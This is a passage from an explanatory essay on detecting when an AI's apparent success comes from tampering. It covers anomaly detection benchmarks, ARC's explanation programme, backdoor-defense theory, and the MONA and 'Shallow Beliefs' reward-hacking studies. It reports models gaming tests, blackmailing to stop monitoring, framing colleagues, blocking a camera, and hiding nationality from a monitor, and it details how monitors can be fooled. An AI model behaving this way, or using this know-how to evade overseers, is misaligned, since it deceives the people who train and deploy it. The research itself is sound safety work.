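- *Probe shift* estimates how much the same kind of change would harm a probe that predicts the model's answers.
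- *Sparse autoencoder features* are a translation of the activations into a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once.

Two other detectors did badly. One, which rephrased the question to see whether the answer changed, averaged 0.51, and the other, which used a probe trained to recognise common misconceptions, averaged 0.64.

Each detector also needed a rule for deciding how abnormal a measurement was. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance. If the activations on a new question are h, and those in the trusted set have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

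(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This measures how far h lies from the average in units of the usual spread. If a single activation averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 is 3 standard deviations away. Another rule, the local outlier factor, flags a case whose surroundings are emptier than those of its nearest neighbours.

Johnston and colleagues tested these detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models that anyone can download. The best detector given only trusted cases beforehand averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that were also given the whole unlabelled test set reached 0.94 and 0.79, but an owner judging one strange night has no such set. Results varied widely between tasks.

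| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Squaring numbers** | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| **Addition** | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| **City populations** | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| **Sentiment of a text** | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Johnston and colleagues concluded that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". The columns for the best detector overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers could use the labels to see which detector had done best, while an overseer has to choose one without knowing this.

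One result favours MAD. When Alice's and Bob's methods gave the same answer, detectors did about as well as when the answers differed, so they were picking up a difference inside the model that its answers didn't show. But it isn't clear that this difference was always in the method the model used. On one arithmetic task, Mistral had barely learned to treat the two sets of names differently, yet the detectors still separated them well, so they may have been responding to the names themselves.

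Running several detectors at once added little. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 or more, so they succeeded and failed in the same places. Attribution-based detectors were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activation-based ones didn't improve the results.

These detectors look for unusual internal activity, which is only a rough substitute for an unusual mechanism. Hard questions can produce unusual activity even when the model answers them honestly, just as the green vault might. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies the need for a better way to divide a network into mechanisms. Popular tools can list which features are active, but they don't isolate the mechanisms that the weights carry out. An overseer may not need a description of each mechanism, as long as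 the anomalies show up.

### What ARC means by an explanation

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an explanation as a text in some formal language that an algorithm reads to estimate how a network behaves. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A computer can still use it, much as it can check a Lean proof that nobody can follow. Unlike a proof, the explanation may rest on reasonable guesses. A typical guess is that two quantities are independent unless there is some reason to think they aren't.

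Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of disaster is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding a disaster by running the network on random inputs would take around 10¹⁸ runs. With the structural knowledge, about three million runs are enough, because estimating each condition separately takes roughly a million.

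The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants these estimates to be *mechanistic*, a term it has not formally defined. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by ARC researcher Mike Winer, offers a rule of thumb: an estimator should never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, and the available explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100 / 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it changes its estimate only for the 100 inputs that were run. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator must not return 1 until it has been given that explanation.

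A model may have learned to behave well whenever somebody is checking. If it has, the checked cases are a poor guide to the unchecked ones. The owner of the SmartVault has the same problem in drawing conclusions about x* from D.

Neyman's thesis connects such an estimator to MAD. Suppose training produces an explanation φ alongside the network, and G is an algorithm that estimates a quantity from an explanation. If φ is adequate, then

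G(average reward on D | φ)

comes out correctly as high. The overseer then computes

G(reward on x* | φ).

If this is also high, the reasons behind the past successes are enough to account for the new one. If it is low although the actual reward was high, the model succeeded on x* for some other reason. The overseer could then search for other explanations that account for D but not x*, as the procedure with ε requires. Neyman warns that searching too hard risks labelling every input anomalous.

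Nobody knows exactly how G should behave. Neyman considered three natural requirements. An estimate should equal the average of the two estimates made with one input fixed at 0 and at 1, it should agree with any proof supplied to G, and an estimated probability should lie between 0 and 1. He proved that no efficient algorithm can meet all three unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, which would also imply P = NP. ARC therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements.

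### Competing with sampling

ARC's recent work has concentrated on a narrower conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results, which gives an expected squared error of

σ² / N,

where σ² is the variance of the output. According to the conjecture, for any design of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, provided that it receives a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network.

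This is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could just contain the average. ARC fixes the problem by splitting the input into two parts and asking the estimator for the average when one part is set to a random value. A short explanation can't list the answers for so many possible values, so it has to include some information about how the network works.

A small example shows why analysis might be more accurate than sampling. Suppose a network takes a random number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Calculus gives the exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average of 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.06.

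*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) extends this kind of calculation to networks with several layers. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out the means, variances and more complicated correlations of the first layer's activations. It then uses these to approximate the second layer's, and so on to the output, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The paper also proves that, for networks of fixed depth and under some technical conditions, the saving grows in proportion to the number of units in each layer.

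The advantage was larger for rare events, which matters for safety because sampling is least useful when a disaster is too rare to appear in any feasible number of runs. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights. Random weights are easier to analyse because they lack the structure that training creates, and a predictor that recognises diamonds consists largely of that structure. ARC has reported substantial partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained.

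For trained networks, ARC also needs a way to find the explanation. It hopes to build the explanation during training, noting each piece of structure as it appears and using about as much computation as the training itself. Winer gives a reason not to wait until training has finished. Most cryptographers believe that somebody could scramble a program so thoroughly that the finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless.

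### The position in 2026

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published Winer's account of how these pieces are meant to fit together. Researchers would watch training, turn the structure they found into explanations, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train it until that estimate was acceptably low. MAD is an optional part of this plan. Winer thinks a working version would solve both reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. But he writes that no one has yet stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence that it is true. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set it aside while trying to understand why models perform well in the first place.

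He also admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into explanations. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

When Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, he described its programme as two bets. One is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result they have met in a computation. Machine learning is the obvious exception so far. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they can't predict the rate by analysing the network. Christiano believes such a network differs from other computations only in being far more complicated.

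The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. People have discovered and explained thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand. Training now finds much more complex behaviour automatically, so Christiano hopes that a similar automatic search could find the explanations. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

Other researchers' experience is a reason for caution. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This isn't direct evidence against ARC's bet, because ARC doesn't need people to be able to interpret the parts. But nobody has yet explained a large trained network in ARC's sense either.

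Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he thinks ARC's next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. He still considers it the most promising single backup if current methods break down. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, November 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.

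## Telling a new good method from a deception

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags successes that came about in an unusual way. It should flag deceptions, but it may also flag a good method that the model has never had to use before.

Suppose that thieves hardly ever come, unlike in the earlier three-reason example, where the SmartVault stopped them on about one night in ten. On 99.94 per cent of the nights in D nobody tries to steal the diamond, on 0.05 per cent the SmartVault stops a theft, and on 0.01 per cent somebody has tampered with the camera. The owner still sets ε to 0.001, so a partial explanation must cover at least 99.9 per cent of the nights.

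| Reasons included | Share of D covered | Kept? | Accounts for a stopped theft? | Accounts for tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three** | 1.0000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **No theft, theft stopped** | 0.9999 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **No theft, tampering** | 0.9995 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **No theft** | 0.9994 | Yes | No | No |
| **Theft stopped, tampering** | 0.0006 | No | – | – |

If x* is a case where a burglar comes and the SmartVault stops him, the explanation "no theft" covers enough of D but doesn't account for what happened on x*. The procedure therefore flags a genuine defence, just as it would flag tampering.

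A smaller ε would help here. Any value from 0.0001 to just under 0.0005 forces every explanation to include stopped thefts but still lets it leave out tampering. But to justify a value of 0.0003, the owner would need about 10,000 clean inspections instead of 3,000. If D contains no attempted thefts, no value of ε works, because the procedure can separate good reasons from bad ones only when the good ones are more common in D.

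The hard task is probably such a case, because the one real solution among its ten million plans probably resembles nothing in D. If the procedure flags that solution along with the 100 fakes, no plan passes, and the fakes still outnumber the real solution 100 to 1 among the flagged plans.

### How broadly to describe a reason

A former ARC researcher who became sceptical of its programme gives an extreme case in which D contains no nanobots, but on x* a robber sends a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The SmartVault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The former researcher doubts anyone can define "the usual reason" so that it includes this defence but excludes tampering.

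Others at ARC agreed that some new situations would cause false alarms, but expected them mainly in outlandish cases. The former researcher expects a false alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. Nobody can settle the disagreement without a working detector.

Describing reasons more broadly would reduce false alarms. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, a co-author of the original report on ELK, said that a model that has learned to add shouldn't set off an alarm when it adds larger numbers than before, because it still uses the same algorithm. Filan objected that a new problem may share only very general principles with old ones. A person learning chess reasons much as they always have, but a description that general also fits a model that has always been waiting for a chance to take over. Such a model behaves well and later attacks for the same broad reason, which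 is that each serves its goal best at the time.

With a narrow description of why an AI has behaved well, a detector would catch one that is waiting to attack. Suppose an AI checks the date every day and plans to attack on day 50, but training lasts only 40 days. Part of the explanation for its good record is that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, and the detector can raise an alarm without predicting what the AI will do. But Xu acknowledged that the same rule would flag a harmless model the first time it received a date in a new year.

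### When an overseer can afford false alarms

If conditions change slowly, an owner can list every mechanism that occurred in D, flag anything else, inspect it, and add it to the list if it proves harmless. Xu suggested that with a million clean cases drawn from the same conditions, the false alarm rate would be around one in a million. The rate would be higher if there are many rare mechanisms. If a thousand mechanisms had each appeared exactly once in the million cases, about one new case in a thousand would involve a mechanism the owner had never seen.

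Inspection is less useful when the AI has to act at once, or when nobody can understand the action. If a meteor were heading for Earth, people would want an AI to try something unprecedented, but might not have time to work out whether its plan was a rescue or an attack.

The Alignment Research Center points out that a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people. The restriction applies to how the diamond comes to appear on camera, so it may allow defences that no person could understand, depending on how the model works internally.

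### Tracing two readings to a common cause

Xu wants the diamond to be in the vault for any reason but to appear on camera for the normal reason. Suppose the devil will spare the diamond only if the SmartVault beats him at chess. The owner doesn't mind that the SmartVault has never played chess before, as long as the camera is still showing a real diamond. The detector should therefore ignore how the diamond stayed safe and examine only what caused the sensor readings.

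To do this, it has to find "the diamond is safe" somewhere in the predictor's calculation. A single sensor isn't enough, because a long chain of events leads to its reading and nothing singles out one of those events. A second sensor helps. Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and the pedestal was empty in enough past cases that each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond in a quarter of cases (0.5 × 0.5). Instead, both do in half of cases, because they respond to the same diamond.

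The *common-cause test* traces each reading back through its causes to the nearest point where the two histories meet.

| What happened | Nearest common cause of the two readings |
|---|---|
| **Nobody tried to steal the diamond** | The diamond is safe |
| **The SmartVault stopped a thief in a new way** | The diamond is safe |
| **Somebody forged both readings** | The tampering |

The Alignment Research Center proposes to carry this out with partial explanations:

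1. Keep every partial explanation that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases in D where both sensors report a diamond.
2. Of these, keep those that also account for each sensor's reading on x*, taken separately.
3. Flag x* if any of the remaining explanations fails to account for both readings together.

A new defence passes the test. An explanation must include the defence to account for either reading on x*, and it must include the link from a safe diamond to both sensors to cover D. An explanation that includes the defence and this link also accounts for the two readings together.

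Tampering fails the test because an explanation can include the forged picture and the forged weight but leave out the possibility of both at once. If each sensor independently goes wrong in one case in 1,000, both go wrong together in one case in a million, so an explanation that assumes this never happens still covers almost all of D. But it doesn't account for the result on x* at all.

Xu illustrates the common-cause test with five levers that each cost $1 to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber, while the fourth and fifth each make one of the two sensors report a diamond. A search for the cheapest plan with good readings selects the last two levers, for $2. If the plan must also pass the test, the search selects the first three, for $3.

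Filan objected that if a capable AI decides to make both sensors report a diamond, that decision is a common cause and seems to explain why they agree. Xu replied that wanting a reading doesn't produce it, so an adequate explanation must describe how the AI manipulated each sensor, but he admitted that he found this area confusing. His reply is less convincing when a single object deceives both sensors. A glass copy with the right look and weight will pass the test if the explanation mentions only an object that looks and weighs like a diamond, though it should fail if the explanation distinguishes diamonds from copies.

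Better sensors might also cause false alarms, since a model that repairs the wiring or helps people concentrate may change how the readings relate to one another. If a vault with five cameras gets a sixth, Xu would judge success by the old five until they had confirmed enough cases to build a new trusted set with all six. This fails if the owner replaces all the cameras at once.

ARC set the test aside in 2022 until it had a clearer idea of what its explanations would look like. Xu said in 2023 that the most likely outcome of the whole approach was that "we just get nothing", but that if it worked at all, it would probably work in new situations as well as familiar ones.

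### Removing parts of the plan

Half-finished tampering tends to look wrong. The related *removal test* relies on this. The owner deletes some of a plan's actions and uses the predictor to see what the sensors would then show, so nobody has to carry out the shortened plan. Suppose a burglar will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. A tampering plan swaps the camera feed and then forges the plate's reading. A protection plan locks the door and then bars the window, because the burglar will use whichever is open.

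| Actions kept | Tampering plan: camera, plate | Protection plan: camera, plate |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | Empty, empty | Empty, empty |
| **Only the first** | Diamond, empty | Empty, empty |
| **Only the second** | Empty, diamond | Empty, empty |
| **Both** | Diamond, diamond | Diamond, diamond |

If only half of the protection plan is carried out, the diamond is not protected, but the sensors all show that it is gone. Carrying out only half of the tampering plan produces conflicting sensor readings. The test doesn't compare the plan with past cases, so it can pass a defence that never occurred in D, even one that uses nanobots.

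The former ARC researcher calls this a clever idea but has several objections. One is that the number of subsets doubles with each added action. Four hundred actions have 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10¹²⁰, so nobody could test them all.

The former researcher thinks a more efficient search would probably get round this, and a simple one often would. If the SmartVault needs ten commands to forge the picture and ten others to forge the weight, removing any one of the twenty spoils one forgery and leaves the other intact. The owner can find the contradiction with at most 400 forecasts, each leaving out a different command. A tampering plan with a backup for every command would pass this test, but leaving out each possible pair of commands takes only 79,800 forecasts.

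Delegation is harder to deal with. Suppose the SmartVault pays somebody to forge both readings. Both sensors show a diamond if it pays and an empty pedestal if it doesn't. No subset of its actions makes the readings contradict each other, because the payment alone leads to both forgeries.

ARC hoped to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation for a deception would include "the accomplice forges the picture" and "the accomplice forges the weight", and removing either one would make the readings disagree. But the explanation for an honest success also includes facts, such as gravity being constant. The former researcher has no idea whether the forecast would stay consistent without that fact, and never understood how the removal was supposed to work.

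The test can also flag a SmartVault that is really protecting the diamond. Suppose the burglar plans to take the diamond and forge both readings, and the SmartVault locks the door and guards the camera and the plate. If the owner keeps only the command that guards the plate, the burglar takes the diamond and forges the picture, but the plate shows an empty pedestal. That contradiction looks just like half-finished tampering. ARC acknowledges this weakness and, according to the former researcher, had no solution.

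In this case, the owner could avoid the false alarm by removing only one action at a time. If the lock is removed, both guarded sensors show the theft. If one of the guards is removed, the diamond is still there and both sensors still show it. But if the locked door protected the camera as well as the diamond, removing the lock would make the sensors contradict each other. An owner who tests only single removals will also miss tampering that has backups.

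The removal test doesn't necessarily need ARC's kind of explanation. If a plan is in English, anyone can delete half the sentences and ask for a new forecast. If it is in a code only the model can decode, researchers can still try crude deletions, or add random noise to the model's internal activity and look for signs of tampering. The former researcher considers such experiments very promising but sees little connection to the rest of ARC's programme.

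### Comparison with a slow trusted model

The overseer would be much less uncertain about what counts as unusual if they had a second model whose answers were known to be good. Suppose a trusted model T solves the same problems as a newer model U but reasons at great length and takes far longer. U has almost always agreed with T during training, and the overseer worries that U will stop agreeing once people rely on it. An anomaly is then any case where U's answer differs from the one T would have given.

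If the overseer has the resources to run T on x*, doing so settles the question. ARC wants to detect the disagreement between T and U in about the time it takes to run U, by finding the parts of U that do the same job as parts of T and would therefore reveal T's output.

The former researcher doubts that such parts exist in general. Suppose U is a strong chess program and T exhaustively searches every continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but U relies on learned judgements about positions, while T judges only finished games. It is hard to see which part of T's search corresponds to U's judgement that a king is exposed, or how comparing the two would reveal that U had played a bad move on purpose. A similar difficulty arises if U answers at once and T writes out long reasoning. The problem is worse if either can search the web, because their agreement then depends partly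 on what is there.

ARC is betting that everything a computer does has a good explanation, and the bet now includes how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. If ARC is right, it may not need to match U's parts with T's.

In the meantime, an overseer can run T on a random sample. But if U gives a bad answer once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The comparison also works only if T can handle the case, and the SmartVault's owner has no trusted model, even a slow one, that can judge the four hundred commands.

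### A number that passes for the wrong reason

All these methods assume that a difference in mechanism leaves a trace that a detector can find in a reasonable time. In an essay for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano asks whether this is always true. His best example of how it might fail comes from tests for prime numbers.

The Fermat test checks whether n is prime without looking for factors. Choose a smaller whole number a, called the base, and divide aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Primes pass for every base, and most other numbers soon fail. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every base. The smallest is

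561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

A number n passes the Fermat test for every base if no prime divides it twice and, for each prime p that divides it, p − 1 divides n − 1. When n is prime, p can only be n itself, so the condition holds. For 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, it holds because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. Primes and composites like 561 pass for different reasons, just as a camera can show a diamond because the diamond is there or because somebody forged the picture.

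For a number chosen at random, the difference hardly matters, because below 10²¹ there are about a trillion primes for every Carmichael number. But suppose somebody searches for a multiple of 17, larger than 17 itself, that passes for every base. No such number is prime, so the search returns 561. Requiring a multiple of 17 removes the real solutions and leaves some of the fakes, as a better burglar does.

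A stronger test, known as Miller–Rabin, exposes 561. Since 560 = 16 × 35, start with 2³⁵, which leaves remainder 263 when divided by 561, and keep squaring. The remainders are

263, 166, 67, 1.

The last step shows that 67² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. If n is prime, x² can leave remainder 1 only when x leaves remainder 1 or n − 1, because n must divide x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. But 67 leaves neither remainder 1 nor remainder 560, so 561 isn't prime. It divides 66 × 68 because 561 = 33 × 17, and 33 divides 66 while 17 divides 68.

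Mathematicians knew about Carmichael numbers for decades before they had a fast test that reliably caught them. Gary Miller published one in 1976, and Michael Rabin adapted it in 1980. Christiano worries that AI training could reach the equivalent of the Fermat test and stop there. It might produce a very accurate predictor of good readings, while nobody could find the more complicated test that separates real successes from fakes. A general method for turning the weak test into the strong one would have to discover something about primes that people learned only in the 1970s, and do so without using any facts about numbers.

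### If nobody could find a stronger test

In that situation, the predictor would in a sense not distinguish plans that protect the diamond from plans that forge the readings, so it couldn't report which kind a plan was, even if it were completely honest. A search could still use its forecasts to find plans that work, including plans that steal the diamond. This would severely weaken the earlier checks.

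| Check | What would happen |
|---|---|
| **Base rates** | They would still apply, but couldn't settle a particular case |
| **Checks that measure the goal itself** | They would still work, because they don't depend on the mechanism |
| **Extra measurements** | They would still help, but only while the sensors were harder to fool than the task was to do |
| **Critics and debate** | They couldn't settle plans that rest on the predictor's forecasts, so the overseer might have to give those plans up |
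| **Asking the model** | Training could reward honest answers, but no reporter could learn to give them |
| **Reading the model's internal activity** | Even a full understanding of the model wouldn't provide a fast way to tell the cases apart |
| **Mechanistic anomaly detection** | It would fail for the same reason |

In December 2022, Christiano guessed that there was a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently" is true and enough to rule out tampering. He didn't know of any calculation with two clearly different mechanisms that nobody could tell apart efficiently, and there are good tests even for primes. But he considered this weak evidence, because the claim covers every possible calculation and is too vague for anyone to search properly for a counterexample. A calculation's result can also depend on a hidden structure without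 revealing it, as when a test proves that a number isn't prime without finding its factors.

### Programs that hide their mechanism

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes a related question as a game. An attacker picks a program, and an input is chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker then writes an altered program that gives a different answer on the trigger but the same answer on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the original program with a random input or the altered program with the trigger. The defender can read all the code and must say which pair it received.

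A defender with unlimited computing time nearly always wins if the altered answers are rare enough for the kind of program involved. If the defender's time is limited and the attacker may use any program of reasonable size, the defender can hardly do better than guess. This second result relies on cryptographic assumptions, including the common belief that a program can be scrambled beyond analysis. The attacker starts with a program whose answers look random, changes one answer, and scrambles the altered program.

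For simpler programs, the defender can win by looking at the mechanism. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each branch. An answer reached after 30 questions applies to only about one in a billion (2³⁰) random inputs. Even in a tree with 1,000 branches, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more questions, while a rare trigger tends to need many. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that needs too many. But a legitimate rule for a very rare situation would also be at the end of a long branch, so outside the game this test would flag good new methods too.

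Looking for unusual activity in each part of a program doesn't always work either. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simple formula on only one input, yet each component receives each possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs. The difference shows up only after someone rewrites the formula in another form.

Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling but could produce a network that is obscure in a looser sense. They also point out that developers can watch the whole training process, which the defender in the game can't. Anyone with the secret key the attacker used to build the altered program could easily spot the trigger.

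The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to build explanations during training and says they should incorporate whatever the model learns. If the model discovered that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the estimate could account for this even if no person knew it. The overseer might then be able to detect a trick that nobody had thought of. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers reward a result according to what caused it.

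Detecting tampering may still be possible even if the two mechanisms can't be told apart in general. A diamond in a vault has a position, a weight and a history, and a predictor that forecasts many different sensors probably has to represent them, whereas a number's primality has little internal structure for a calculation to represent. Christiano suggests defining what it means for a model to know that it is tampering, designing detectors that work whenever it does know, and monitoring whether its understanding is good enough for the detectors to work. He describes this as more of a vague catch-all than a worked-out method.

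## Deciding what to do with a success that stays unexplained

Even after every check, the SmartVault's owner may not know why the camera will show a diamond in the morning. The owner then has to decide whether to carry out the four hundred commands and whether to reward the SmartVault for them in training. These are separate decisions, although people often merge them. An owner can carry out a plan without rewarding it, or turn it down without penalising it.

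### Whether to carry out the plan

Suppose the owner could instead send the diamond to a bank for the night. Compared with that, a real success gains 1 and a false one loses 20. If p is the chance that the success is false, carrying out the plan gains on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p.

This is positive only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

On the hard task, false successes outnumber real ones 100 to 1 before any checks. Each independent check that catches 90 per cent of fakes and passes every real success divides that ratio by ten. After three such checks, about 9 per cent of the plans that pass are false, and carrying one out loses 0.9 on average. After four, about 1 per cent are false and the average gain is 0.8, so the owner needs four checks.

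The answer changes if nobody can reverse the loss.

| If the success is false, the owner | Loss | Act only if the chance of falsehood is below | Checks needed on the easy task | Checks needed on the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finds out quickly and recovers the diamond** | 2 | 33% | 0 | 3 |
| **Has to buy another diamond** | 20 | 4.8% | 0 | 4 |
| **Loses something nobody can replace** | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 6 |

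Six independent checks are hard to find. Suppose 1 per cent of fakes use a trick that defeats every check. On the hard task, as many fakes as real successes would then pass, so the odds that a passing result is fake would never fall below even, however many checks the owner added. Even with a loss of 20, four checks are enough only if fewer than about 0.04 per cent of fakes use such a trick. To be 95 per cent confident of that, the owner would have to try the checks on about 7,500 representative fakes and find that none passed them all.

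When a loss would be permanent, changing the plan is therefore often better than adding another check. The owner could try the commands with a less valuable stone in the vault, or carry out only the reversible commands and then inspect the room before going on.

### Why a reward has wider effects

Carrying out the plan affects only one night, but rewarding it changes the model, which affects every later night and every other building that uses it.

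Rewarding a false success can also change a model's behaviour well beyond the rewarded task. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a language model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and its instructions hinted at both tricks. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that never learned to cheat did not behave worse in these situations.

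When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, models still cheated, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect in advance by training a model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults. The model came to speak well of cheating, but after it learned to cheat, its average misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's stated attitude to cheating will limit the damage from rewarding it.

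By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, so the experiment doesn't show what one mistaken reward among thousands would do. But Wang and colleagues also conclude in their survey that flawed scoring can teach a model a general habit of exploiting whatever scores it.

An owner who carries out an unexplained plan can leave that night out of the training data until somebody has examined the diamond. Many training methods compare each reward with an average, so giving the plan a reward of zero instead would teach the model to avoid it, even if it was another Move 37.

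### Rewarding only steps the overseer can see the point of

Finding the diamond in place doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reward for the outcome strengthens every command that came before it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training signal for step i includes later rewards:

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …,

where r_i is the reward at step i and γ sets how much later rewards count. If command 212 replaces the live camera picture, it gets credit for the good picture the next morning. *MONA* replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

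r_i + approval of step i.

To withhold approval, the owner doesn't have to recognise command 212 as tampering, and only has to see no reason why it would help.

This removes the incentive for reward hacking that needs several steps to work. It doesn't help when a single step earns a high reward by deception, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge.

The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA on three tasks and gave both methods the same feedback.

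| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| **Write tests for a program, then write the program** | Very easy tests, and programs that passed them but did badly on better tests | Lower scores in training, but better programs |
| **Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary** | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality, and decisions that used it | Decisions about as good as possible without nationality |
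| **Push one box into a hole watched by a camera** | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, but in one example it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's decisions changed too.

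The camera task is the closest to the SmartVault. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data released for a neural-network version. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs. The agent trained with MONA never did, and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of runs.

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The summaries again contained the hidden nationality, because conveying it led to better decisions. For the same reason, the SmartVault's owner can't base approval of commands on the predictor's forecast. Doing so would again give command 212 credit for the picture.

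An overseer can make a similar mistake without a simulator. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) suggested to Lindner, one of MONA's developers, that foresight is dangerous when it is partial. Suppose an AI proposes a company structure that will make large profits through fraud. An overseer who foresees only the profits will approve it, whereas one who also foresees the fraud will refuse, and one who foresees neither has no reason to approve. Lindner agreed, but thought an overseer was less likely to foresee only the profits than to foresee both or neither.

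In the camera task, the approval came from an exact calculation of how useful each move was, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained to predict whether a move would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The pilot shows that an approval signal good enough to teach the task is hard to build. It doesn't show whether learned approval is safe, because Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat.

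### What MONA gives up

*MONA* itself gives Move 37 as an example of a step whose merit becomes clear only afterwards and which would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn this way.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, isn't sure that Move 37 would be lost. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move, and the commentators found it unusual but seemed to see some sense in it, so a top player might have given it a fair rating. Filan thinks some of the opening moves AI programs have discovered are better examples, because people understood them only after seeing about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

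Lindner expects MONA to allow performance well beyond human level, because people can recognise good ideas they would never have had. He often reads a research proposal he wouldn't have thought of and immediately sees that somebody should carry it out. His argument seems right for research proposals, which come with reasons, but it is less reassuring for the SmartVault, where the only reason for a command may be a pattern in millions of records.

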